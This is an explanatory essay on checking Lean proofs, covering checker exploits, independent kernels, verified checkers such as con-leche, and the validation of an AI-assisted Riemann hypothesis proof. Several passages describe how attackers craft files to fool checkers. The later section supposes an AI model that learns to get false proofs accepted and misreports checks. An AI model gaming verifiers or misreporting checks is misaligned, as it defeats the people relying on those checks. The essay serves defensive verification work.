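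Two rechecking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. According to Lean's notice *Deprecated*, lean4checker has come with Lean since version 4.28.0 under the name leanchecker. SafeVerify is a community tool that also compares a solution with a reference statement. Both read olean files, so they loaded the malformed number exactly as Hanson had made it and passed it to the same arithmetic code.

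Comparator rejected the proof. When lean4export wrote the number out as text, it became 4,294,967,296, an ordinary number smaller than 2⁶³ − 1. One of the two contradictory statements was now false, so its proof no longer checked.

Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, called the number a red herring. He expected that a crafted olean file with pointers to the wrong parts of memory could produce the same result, and he thought no kernel could guard every pointer it followed. In his view, it is reasonable for Lean's kernel to depend on ordinary Lean code having built all its data. Reading the data back from text ensures this. Because the text contains none of the author's memory, Comparator can also safely run Lean's kernel inside its own process.

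SafeVerify's developer had a fix within about six hours. The tool was supposed to ban definitions marked unsafe, but it checked for them after replaying the proof, and the replay had already skipped them. It now checks before the replay. This blocks Hanson's method but leaves the general weakness that Böving described, because SafeVerify still loads olean files.

Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant in the thread, asked why ordinary users should care. He was more worried that opening a stranger's Lean file runs the stranger's code on his computer. Böving replied that this kind of attack mattered to people who run automated competitions, and that Lean needed an official judge to settle claims made online. Comparator began as a tool for an AI mathematics competition, whose organisers had to grade proofs that no person would read.

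### The Lean Kernel Arena

Tampering aside, the remaining question is whether different checkers make the same mistakes. For Lean, the best public evidence comes from the Arena, a website that runs every submitted checker on the same exported files. *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) listed five checkers in February 2026, and the website had 36 by late November.

The suite contains 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. The Arena does not count it as an error if a checker declines a test that uses a feature it does not support. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, since that is the worst mistake they can make.

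The largest valid test is Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose export is 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines long. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 25 checkers that accept it. The fastest takes 63 seconds of processor time, estimated from the number of instructions it executes, and the official kernel takes about 34 minutes. In 2025 Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, thought full rechecking was too slow to use while training an AI model. That objection is much weaker at the speed of the fastest checkers.

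*Some of the checkers in the Arena, late November 2026*

| Checker | Language | Origin | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | Lean's own kernel | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | Port of the official kernel | 0 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| nanoda | Rust | Separate implementation | 0 | 0 | 16.0 min |
| nanobruijn | Rust | Fork of nanoda | 0 | 0 | 13.1 min |
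| kiota | Rust | Written from scratch | 0 | 2 | 36.8 min |
| mini | Lean | Written from scratch, incomplete | 0 | 21 | Declined |

Of the 36 checkers, 15 reject all 97 invalid proofs. Another 12 accept none of them but give no answer on some. The remaining nine accept at least one. One of these, metalean-fast, still accepts the test based on the Collatz bug, four months after Lean's developers fixed the official kernel.

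The tests are public and include many past exploits, so developers can keep fixing their checkers until they pass. A checker with a perfect score may still have bugs that no test covers.

### What the checkers have in common

The 36 entries include fewer than 36 separate implementations of Lean's rules. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official C++ code and "not really an independent implementation". That is why it shared the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda, meaning it started from a copy of nanoda's code. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and as a nightly build. Two more entries, kefir-wasm and pestka-wasm, have the same version numbers as kefir and pestka. So at least five of the 36 derive from another entry, and there may well be more.

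Other checkers are separate implementations. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel that its author wrote from scratch. It derives some facts about inductive types that the export file also supplies, so a false entry for one of them cannot lead to a wrong result. There are also kernels written in COBOL, the typesetting language TeX, and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.

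Writing the second checker in a different programming language protects it from faults in the first checker's compiler and runtime. Nanoda, for example, avoided August's reference-counting fault because it is written in Rust. Carneiro acknowledged that there were reasons not to write a truly independent verifier in Lean. But a different language does not protect against a misunderstanding of the logic, because a programmer who misunderstands the logic will do so in any language.

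Lean's checkers are especially prone to sharing errors because they lack a complete written specification, and in practice their developers consult the official kernel. When the Arena opened, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. This was harmless, since nobody could use it to prove False, but Breitner thought that checkers should agree with the official kernel even on cosmetic points because they had little else to follow. Bailey added the missing check the same day. Each correction of this kind makes disagreements easier to interpret, but it also brings the checkers closer to the official kernel's version of the rules, so they may all copy any error in it.

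The errors that remain in the Arena are clustered. The nine faulty checkers wrongly accept invalid proofs 29 times in total, all on just 14 of the 97 tests. If the errors were independent, about three tests would have produced errors in more than one checker. Seven did, and one of those produced errors in six. These results show that some proofs are much harder to judge than others. They don't measure how often two carefully written kernels would fail together, because some of the nine may share code and the tests are deliberately awkward cases.

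### The arithmetic of shared failures

If two checkers accept a randomly chosen bad proof with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures are independent, the probability that both accept it is p₁ × p₂. For example, if each probability were 1 in 1,000, the probability that both accept it would be 1 in a million.

Now suppose that both checkers have the same failure rate p, and that a share β of each one's failures comes from a cause that affects both. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. The chance that both accept the bad proof is

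βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1/1,000 and β = 1/10, again chosen only for illustration, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so the total is about βp. The second checker makes a bad result 10 times less likely, instead of the 1,000 times less likely it would be if the checkers failed independently.

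A third checker adds almost no protection if the common cause affects it too, because the βp term stays the same. Reducing β therefore matters more than adding checkers. Someone who already runs the official kernel and nanoda would gain little from adding nanobruijn, except protection against mistakes in the parts that its author rewrote.

Failures can be correlated even when the programs share no code. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that is hard for one program is hard for the rest. Suppose that 1 bad proof in 100 is tricky, that any given checker accepts a tricky proof a tenth of the time, and that no checker ever accepts the other 99. Each checker then accepts 1 bad proof in 1,000. If two checkers err independently on the tricky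 proofs, both accept a tricky proof 1 time in 100, or 1 bad proof in 10,000 overall. This is the same rate as with β = 1/10, even though the checkers share only the problem they are solving.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed the same remedy, called N-version programming, for aircraft and nuclear plants. Several teams would each write a program from the same specification, and the machine would follow the majority result. The promised reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes.

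John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

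Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

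Some of the shared failures came from the same mistaken assumption. For instance, programmers independently assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results.

In the experiment, adding a second program still greatly reduced failures. According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, that second number would have been less than one. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50, compared with nearly 2,000 under independence. Students wrote these programs for a single problem, so the exact factor does not apply to proof checkers.

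Lean's developers fixed seven soundness bugs in its kernel during the summer of 2026. nanoda had at least one of the same bugs, the August one that let a user read data out of a proof. One in seven is close to the illustrative β of one in ten, but seven cases are far too few to estimate β.

### An author who looks for the overlap

All these calculations concern bad proofs that arrive by chance. But Lean's main checkers are free to download, so an attacker can try a proof on all of them in private and publish it only if they all accept it.

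A model can raise its chance of getting a bad proof past two checkers simply by submitting more of them. Each of DeepSeek's training rounds produced 8,192 proofs. If a model generated that many bad proofs at random, and a pair of checkers passed 1 in 10,000, at least one would get through about 56% of the time. If the pair passed 1 in a million, the chance would be under 1%.

An attacker who reads the code can do much better than this. The attacker's success depends on whether any proof exists that all the checkers wrongly accept, and on how much work it takes to find. Such a proof may exist even if it is one in a trillion. Average failure rates, even when corrected for β, don't measure either factor.

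Additional checkers still make an attack harder. Comparator's manual gives the condition for trusting a result as "The lean or the nanoda kernel are correct", so the attacker has to defeat both. Finding a bug in each is not always enough, because a single proof must exploit both bugs. A proof that exploits a bug in the first checker normally contains an invalid step, which the second checker will reject unless it has a bug that affects the same step.

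Kumar's false disproof got past this obstacle because the official kernel never checked the phantom argument, so any bad expression that the old nanoda accepted would work there. A bug that makes a kernel skip an argument like this is easy to combine with other bugs, while one that needs a precisely shaped expression may not combine with any. The August bug took even less effort to exploit because it was in both kernels, so a single discovery defeated both checkers.

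Under Lean 4.35.0's strict setting, a single proof that exploits separate bugs would now have to pass every kernel. After the Collatz case, The Lean Language Reference promised funding for more independent implementations and more testing. By the arithmetic above, the independence of the implementations matters more than their number.

Adding checkers can also have a drawback, because many of them reject or decline some valid proofs. In the Arena, lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 valid tests, including a 1.5-gigabyte development called *navier-stokes-euler*. Requiring every checker to accept a proof would exclude valid work of this kind, and users who see many false alarms may stop investigating them.

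A false proof only has to pass the checkers that exist when an attacker publishes it, but anyone who keeps the export file can also run it through every later version.

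## Proving the checker itself correct

Running several checkers catches a bad proof only if at least one of them rejects it, whereas a correctness theorem for a checker covers every proof that anyone could submit.

Correctness theorems for a checker come in two kinds. If the checker accepts a proof of a statement P, a derivability theorem guarantees that P follows by the rules of a specified logic, while a truth theorem guarantees that P is true in a model of the logic, where False is never true.

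The difference matters if the logic is faulty. A program can implement an inconsistent logic perfectly and accept a proof of False, and its derivability theorem will still be true. A truth theorem rules out accepting such a proof. Neither theorem requires a checker to accept every valid proof, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy both.

### Why a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency

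Truth theorems run into a limit that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. His second incompleteness theorem concerns any system T that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a machine can check. If T is consistent, T cannot prove that it is. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it. "This statement has a proof in T" then becomes a claim about numbers, which T can express.
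2. Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in T".
3. Suppose G had a proof in T. Confirming that a proof is valid is a calculation, and T can reproduce it, so T would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, G has no proof.
4. One can write out step 3 as a formal proof inside T. The result is a proof in T of "if T is consistent, then G".
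5. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent.

A truth theorem for a checker that accepts every valid Lean proof implies that Lean's logic has no proof of False. Proving that theorem in Lean with no further assumption would show that Lean is inconsistent. People who verify checkers therefore add an assumption, prove something weaker or work in a stronger logic. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen used a stronger logic for Milawa, the self-verifying prover that Kumar recommended to Schmalz. Milawa's logic is weak enough that they could prove it sound in HOL4.

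Lean's logic is much stronger, even without its axioms. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, showed that two of Lean's universes, plus the principle that every statement is true or false, are enough to prove the consistency of ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. The proof does not need Lean's axiom of choice either. ZF therefore cannot prove even this fragment of Lean consistent, because it could then prove its own consistency too.

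Proving Lean's full logic consistent requires an even stronger assumption. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the logic is consistent exactly when ZFC set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

### From HOL Light's self-verification to Candle

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to prove two theorems about its own logic, which includes an axiom that an infinite set exists. One is that the logic without this axiom is consistent, and its proof needs no added assumption. The other is that the full logic is consistent, which Harrison proved by adding an axiom that supplies a much larger set. Both proofs interpret types as non-empty sets and terms as their elements, and show that each primitive rule derives only true statements from true statements.

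Harrison also rewrote the kernel's OCaml functions, including the error-prone code for renaming variables, as definitions in HOL Light and proved those correct. But he did the rewriting by hand and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. The proof would therefore have exposed neither the contradictions in HOL88 and Isabelle, which arose from definitions, nor Adams's trick of altering a constant's name, which relied on OCaml.

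Kumar, Rob Arthan, Myreen and Scott Owens later moved the work to HOL4 and added definitions. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, extended the proof from the source code to the machine code that the processor executes. It runs on CakeML, a programming language similar to OCaml whose compiler has been proved correct in HOL4. The proof establishes that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

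The theorem holds whatever code a user runs during the session, because Candle's developers proved that CakeML lets only the kernel create theorems.

Candle's correctness proof assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, that the formal description of the processor is accurate, and that the operating system runs the program as described. A processor description can be wrong, as CakeML's once was. HOL4's unverified kernel checked the whole proof. Candle checks only proofs in higher-order logic, so it can't directly check a Lean or Rocq proof.

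### MetaRocq's weaker claim

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues in the MetaRocq group present a derivability theorem in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025). They wrote down the typing rules of Rocq's core logic and a program that checks terms against them, then proved in Rocq that the program accepts a term exactly when the rules allow it. While proving that the program never rejects a valid term, they found that Coq's own kernel rejected some, and the developers corrected it in version 8.14.

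The proof assumes that evaluating a well-typed term always terminates. Termination would imply that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove it inside Rocq unless Rocq is inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as replacing a trusted code base with a "trusted theory base", meaning that readers still have to trust the rules of the logic but no longer the checker's code.

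The published checker omits modules, template polymorphism and one rule for comparing functions. It also has no counterpart to the virtual machine or the native compiler, and its proof assumes that a suitable guard checker exists instead of verifying Rocq's. Rocq's bugs are concentrated in these features, so more than half of the bugs on the 2024 list are outside the scope of the proof.

### Lean4Lean

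Carneiro wrote lean4lean to restore the external checking that Lean had lost in the move to version 4, and to have a kernel written in a language that supports proofs about programs. At the time of the paper, it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, mainly because Lean's compiler produced slower code than C++ compilers did.

The specification has six forms of expression and one central relation, equality of two expressions at a given type. An expression has type A if it equals itself at type A. Carneiro proved basic properties of this relation and verified some representative functions of the checker against it.

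An open-ended rule handles inductive types by letting a definition add new equations to the logic. For the natural numbers, one such equation makes a recursive function applied to 0 equal to its base case. As written, the rule would also allow the equation true = false, so each theorem about the relation has to restrict which equations are allowed. Carneiro had not yet worked out exactly which equations a valid inductive definition adds, and called this the largest remaining piece of theoretical work.

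The lean4lean project exposed a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, which the developers then fixed, but it missed the Collatz bug because the proof did not yet cover inductive types. Carneiro called lean4lean's code a "carbon copy" of the official kernel, so a finished correctness proof would also be good indirect evidence that the original is correct. In October 2026, de Moura expected the proof within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

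### Moving inductive types out of the kernel

A kernel is also easier to verify if it does less. In the Lean users' forum thread *kernel extension*, Breitner (July 2024) proposed taking most of the work on nested types out of the kernel.

The kernel currently uses the code that contained the Collatz bug to turn a nested type into ordinary types that refer to each other. For a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees, it checks Tree together with an auxiliary type, ListTree. One can then combine these two into a single type, TreeGen, with a label that is either "tree" or "list". A TreeGen labelled "tree" stores one labelled "list", and a TreeGen labelled "list" is either empty or stores one TreeGen with each label. Tree becomes an abbreviation for TreeGen with the label "tree".

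Lean 3 did the whole translation outside the kernel. Carneiro recalled in the thread that this translation was "both buggy and incomplete", but nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, as Paulson's argument for small kernels predicts.

Carneiro said he would love to see nested types leave the kernel, but he objected to part of Breitner's proposal. Breitner wanted to define the simpler types first and then substitute the ones the user had asked for, along with their computation rules. Adding such rules afterwards can make the kernel's evaluation loop forever. Carneiro asked for a precise description of the new behaviour and ideally a soundness proof, not just "it seems like it should work".

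That October, Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where a programming mistake would make the kernel unsound, the handling of mutual types would be high on his list. Arthur Adjedj agreed and pointed out that the kernel never type-checked the induction rules it generated. Both thought a check would take little work and could do no harm. Lean's developers added one in August 2026, after a malformed rule had led to a proof of False.

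Adjedj's current rework of the kernel, which Lean's developers call the Kernel Logic Renovation, changes the logic so that checkers become easier to write.

### How con-leche came to be written

In July 2026, Breitner was on parental leave and that summer's kernel bugs were being widely discussed. Waiting for Carneiro to finish lean4lean's proof seemed the best option, but Breitner wanted something sooner.

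On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps. It was to start from nanoda's code and include a small LCF-style prover for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified a Lean expression e to e′, it would also prove that [e] = [e′], where [e] is the set-theoretic meaning of e. Whenever it found that e had type t, it would prove that [e] was a member of [t]. This would not show that the checker was correct in general, but each proof it accepted would come with a justification in a simpler logic.

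After a few weeks this program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. It spent much of its time constructing the set-theoretic statements and passing them around.

Function application also created extra work. Suppose f is a function on A that takes x to b. The checker can validly replace f(a) with b, after substituting a for x, only if a belongs to A. In type theory, f(a) can have a type only if a has the right type, so no separate check is needed. In set theory, f(a) usually gets a default value, such as the empty set, when a is outside A. That default may happen to belong to the expected set, so f(a) being in that set doesn't show that a is in A. Breitner's program therefore had to recompute the types before each such step, although the answer was probably never in doubt. He called this extra work the "certification tax" and eventually abandoned the program.

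The attempt did produce Breitner's tool for building inductive types from five basic ones. It grew out of the program's proofs of the computation rules for nested types. When Breitner announced the tool on 17 August, he said it might help others write a verified checker.

### What con-leche's theorem covers

Con-leche is a verified checker, so its correctness proof covers all inputs in advance and adds no work when the program runs. De Moura calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent.

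The theorem concerns environments, the collections of definitions and theorems that a kernel has accepted. Every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's logic. Since False is not true in any model, con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, as does a large part of modern mathematics.

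A missing check like the one behind the Collatz bug would have made this theorem unprovable or false. A proof like con-leche's guards against bugs in the checking code but not against faults in the runtime, such as August's reference-counting bug.

The theorem allows con-leche to decline proofs it cannot handle, and early versions did not support every inductive type. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 declined that proof because of a single reflexive type. A reflexive type has a constructor that stores a function returning elements of the type. For example, a tree node can use such a function to store one branch for every natural number. A newer version of con-leche supports the type and accepted the proof.

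Con-leche is also fast, so the usual objection that a verified program is too slow for everyday use doesn't apply to it. To check Mathlib, it executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel and takes about 100 seconds on eight threads. It checked the 1,468,418 declarations in the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80 threads.

Claude (the Fable and Opus models) wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. Carneiro had worked on lean4lean for years, while con-leche was ready within about eleven weeks of Breitner's first request to Claude. An AI-written proof doesn't need a trustworthy author if the kernel that checks it is sound. But The Lean Language Reference recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and it would be odd to exempt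 the proof that a checker's reputation depends on.

### What still has to be right

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that con-leche and con-ron "cannot accept a false proof". This is accurate for the checking algorithm, but the programs people run also depend on several other things.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and a bug in that kernel might have let it accept a bad proof. Having con-leche check the proof too would add little, since a checker that accepted everything would also accept its own proof. Checks by other kernels are more informative. Lean Kernel Arena's tests include one named con-leche, which appears to be an export of the checker and its proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists this test as accepted in 3.6 minutes by version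 4.35.0, which contains the summer's repairs. Lean4lean and the separately written kiota accept it too. So does the Python checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"*, but that program also accepts four of the Arena's invalid proofs, so its result is weaker evidence.

An honest mistake in con-leche's proof is very unlikely to have passed all of these, because it would have had to trigger a kernel bug by accident, and the kernel bugs found in the summer of 2026 needed deliberately constructed input. Deliberate deception is harder to rule out, but the official kernel and kiota would both have to wrongly accept the same file.

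Compilation is a bigger gap, as illustrated by the substring bug that Trail of Bits found. If con-leche relied on a library function whose compiled code did not match its definition, the program could accept a bad proof even though its theorem would still be true.

Breitner made con-ron to reduce this risk. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Running both checkers helps because they have different compilers and runtimes, which con-leche's proof doesn't cover. They share the algorithm and the specification, so con-ron doesn't help if either is wrong in a way the proof missed. Con-ron also depends on Aeneas representing Rust correctly. Candle avoids the compiler risk by using a verified compiler, and de Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's.

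A checker might also receive the wrong input. Con-leche's theorem is about the environment in memory, and a fault in the exporter or in the code that reads the export file could produce a valid environment that differs from what the author wrote. Lean4lean can bypass the exporter by reading compiled files directly, but this loses the protection that exported text provides. Con-leche also has its own mode for comparing a theorem with the intended statement, which provides a check on Comparator.

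Hardware faults are the easiest to deal with, because anyone can repeat the check on another machine.

Rerunning the proof will not reveal a mistake in the specification, so someone has to read the definition of a model and confirm that it gives "for all", equality and the natural numbers their usual meanings. Lean4lean's proof will help, since it checks a program against typing rules rather than directly against a model. But con-leche's model follows one that Carneiro devised, so an error in Carneiro's model could affect both projects.

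Mathematicians have also compared Lean's logic with set theory on paper. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translated that type theory back into set theory with inaccessible cardinals added. Hales finds this somewhat reassuring for people used to set theory.

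Such translations show that one system is consistent if the other is, but two such systems can still prove different things. For example, if the usual set theory is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it remains consistent after one adds the axiom "the usual set theory is inconsistent". The enlarged system then proves a false statement about natural numbers. Bresolin and Mamino showed that Lean's logic and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

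## How much risk remains when an AI-generated proof is accepted

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at the negative even integers. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis.

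Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments, and no paper for referees to read. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. However honest he was, he therefore could not vouch for the code, because no person had followed all of it.

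A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives them in plain words: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one that was stated, and whether the proof depends on a kernel bug.

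### Reading the statement

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing each condition. Without the one about even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however, and because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's version equals (γ − log 4π)/2 at that point, about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant.

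When David Loeffler, a specialist, first announced a one-line formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Whether the statement was correct depended on the value at 1, which nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because it is not 0, Lean can prove the two versions equivalent.

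There is also some mathematical evidence that the statement is right. According to Maier, volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A badly misstated version of the hypothesis would be unlikely to imply this inequality.

Alpöge's release also proves results about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. The statements of these results came with the proof, not from Mathlib. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they also covered real part 0, because some of these functions have zeros there. In total, a reader has to understand about twenty lines, plus the Mathlib definitions they rely on.

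### Building the proof and matching it to the statement

The second question is whether the code compiles, and even an expert may lack the hardware to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. As he recounts on the Xena blog, he told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

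Dozens of people reported building the Riemann proof successfully and getting the same export file, so a fault or break-in on one person's computer cannot explain the result. Volunteers also got the same file when they built the proof in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine.

To answer the third question, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one in that file.

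### What each check rules out

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his checks on the day of the release.

*Checks by Sutherland on 20 November 2026 (times in UTC)*

| Check | Result | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile with Lean 4.33.1 | All 175,187 modules compile without errors; finished at 16:43 | Missing or broken code |
| Compare library files with the official copies | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others match byte for byte | A doctored definition in the library |
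| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | A gap, an extra assumption or reliance on compiled code |
| Replay the compiled files through Lean's kernel | Accepts all 175,187 modules; finished at about 18:17 | A theorem that skipped the kernel during the build |
| Run nanoda on the export | Accepts it after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | A bug in Lean's kernel that nanoda does not share |
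| Run con-leche on the export | Accepts 1,468,418 declarations after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | A mistake in the checking algorithm, or an inconsistency in Lean's logic |
| Match the theorems with con-leche | All five agree with the challenge | A changed definition or a weaker theorem |
| Run lean4lean on the compiled files | Accepts all 175,187 modules; finished at about 21:55 | A slip in the official C++ code that the port does not repeat |

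Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, and passed when Sutherland raised it.

Some of these checks make up for weaknesses in others. Lean 4.33.1 contains the fixes for the summer's kernel bugs but still has the faulty substring function that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof can exploit that fault only through *native_decide*, which would have added a fourth axiom to the list. The audit command that prints the list can miss an axiom, but Comparator checks the axioms again in the export.

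The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier, describing the following morning, reports that the official kernel's run on the main proof was unfinished, although Comparator had completed a full run on the combined proof of Robin's inequality. The statement may refer to the Comparator run or to a run by somebody else.

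On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Comparator's strictest mode ran for five hours on this version and that all six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein had to run Comparator without the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs agreed. The six kernels represent at most three separate designs, because some are ports or translations of others. The shorter proof leaves far less room to hide an exploit, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, and Sutherland had not formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

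Claude was involved in producing much of this evidence. It helped write the proof, it wrote con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model that had learned to get false proofs accepted might also misreport a check. Sutherland published the export file with its hash, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the runs by hand instead of trusting these reports.

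### A formula for the remaining risk

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" in the proof was "approximately zero". That chance depends on more than the quality of the checkers.

Let π be the share of submitted proofs that are wrong, e the chance that the checks pass a wrong one, and s the chance that they pass a right one. The value of s is below 1 because checkers sometimes run out of memory or decline valid proofs. Out of N submissions, πeN are wrong and pass, while (1 − π)sN are right and pass. The chance that an accepted proof is wrong is therefore

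πe / (πe + (1 − π)s)

The value of e is tiny for an honest author, whose mistakes are unrelated to the kernel's bugs, and larger for an author who searches for a bug to exploit.

*Chance that an accepted proof is wrong, with invented inputs and s = 0.9*

| Author | Problem | π | e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Routine lemma | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| Honest | Famous open problem | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 900 |
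| Searching | Routine lemma | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 90 |
| Searching | Famous open problem | 0.999 | 1 in 100 | About 92 in 100 |

In the last row, wrong proofs that pass make up 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 of all submissions, and right proofs that pass make up 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. An accepted proof is probably wrong, even though the same checkers reject 99% of this author's wrong proofs, because right proofs of famous conjectures are so rare. Reducing the risk to 1 in 1,000 on such a problem would require an e of about one in a million.

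For a searching author, the table's value of e, 1 in 100, is a reader's degree of belief that a usable hole exists and that this author can find it. It is not really a frequency, because someone who tests proofs in private submits only one that passes.

For the Riemann proof, π should be much lower than for the proofs of the hypothesis that people announce every year. Almost all of those are wrong, which puts their π close to 1, but few of them would compile. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that cranks had so far been unable to get their Lean code to compile. The proof considered here came out of months of directed work by a serious number theorist.

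As for e, a single file would have had to exploit faults in the repaired official kernel, in nanoda and in the unproved software around con-leche. The exploit would also have had to still work after a rewrite that removed more than 99% of the lines. Nobody can quantify this exactly, but Sutherland's description is fair. It depends on work by dozens of people, which very few AI-generated proofs will receive.

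### What a clean record can and cannot bound

One might hope to estimate e from experience. Suppose each wrong proof has the same chance e of passing, independently of the others. The chance that none of n wrong proofs passes is (1 − e)ⁿ. If n have gone by without a failure, the largest value of e that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the left side is close to exp(−ne). Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, the upper bound on e is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testing a thousand wrong proofs without a failure gives a bound of about 0.3%, and testing a million gives about three in a million.

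Only wrong proofs that a checker had the opportunity to accept count as trials. Honest users supply these whenever they make a mistake and Lean reports an error. If each of Lean's 250,000 editor installations had produced only ten such mistakes, the number of trials, n, would be 2.5 million and the bound on the failure rate would be a little over one in a million. The weak point is the assumption of zero failures, because the record shows only that nobody noticed one.

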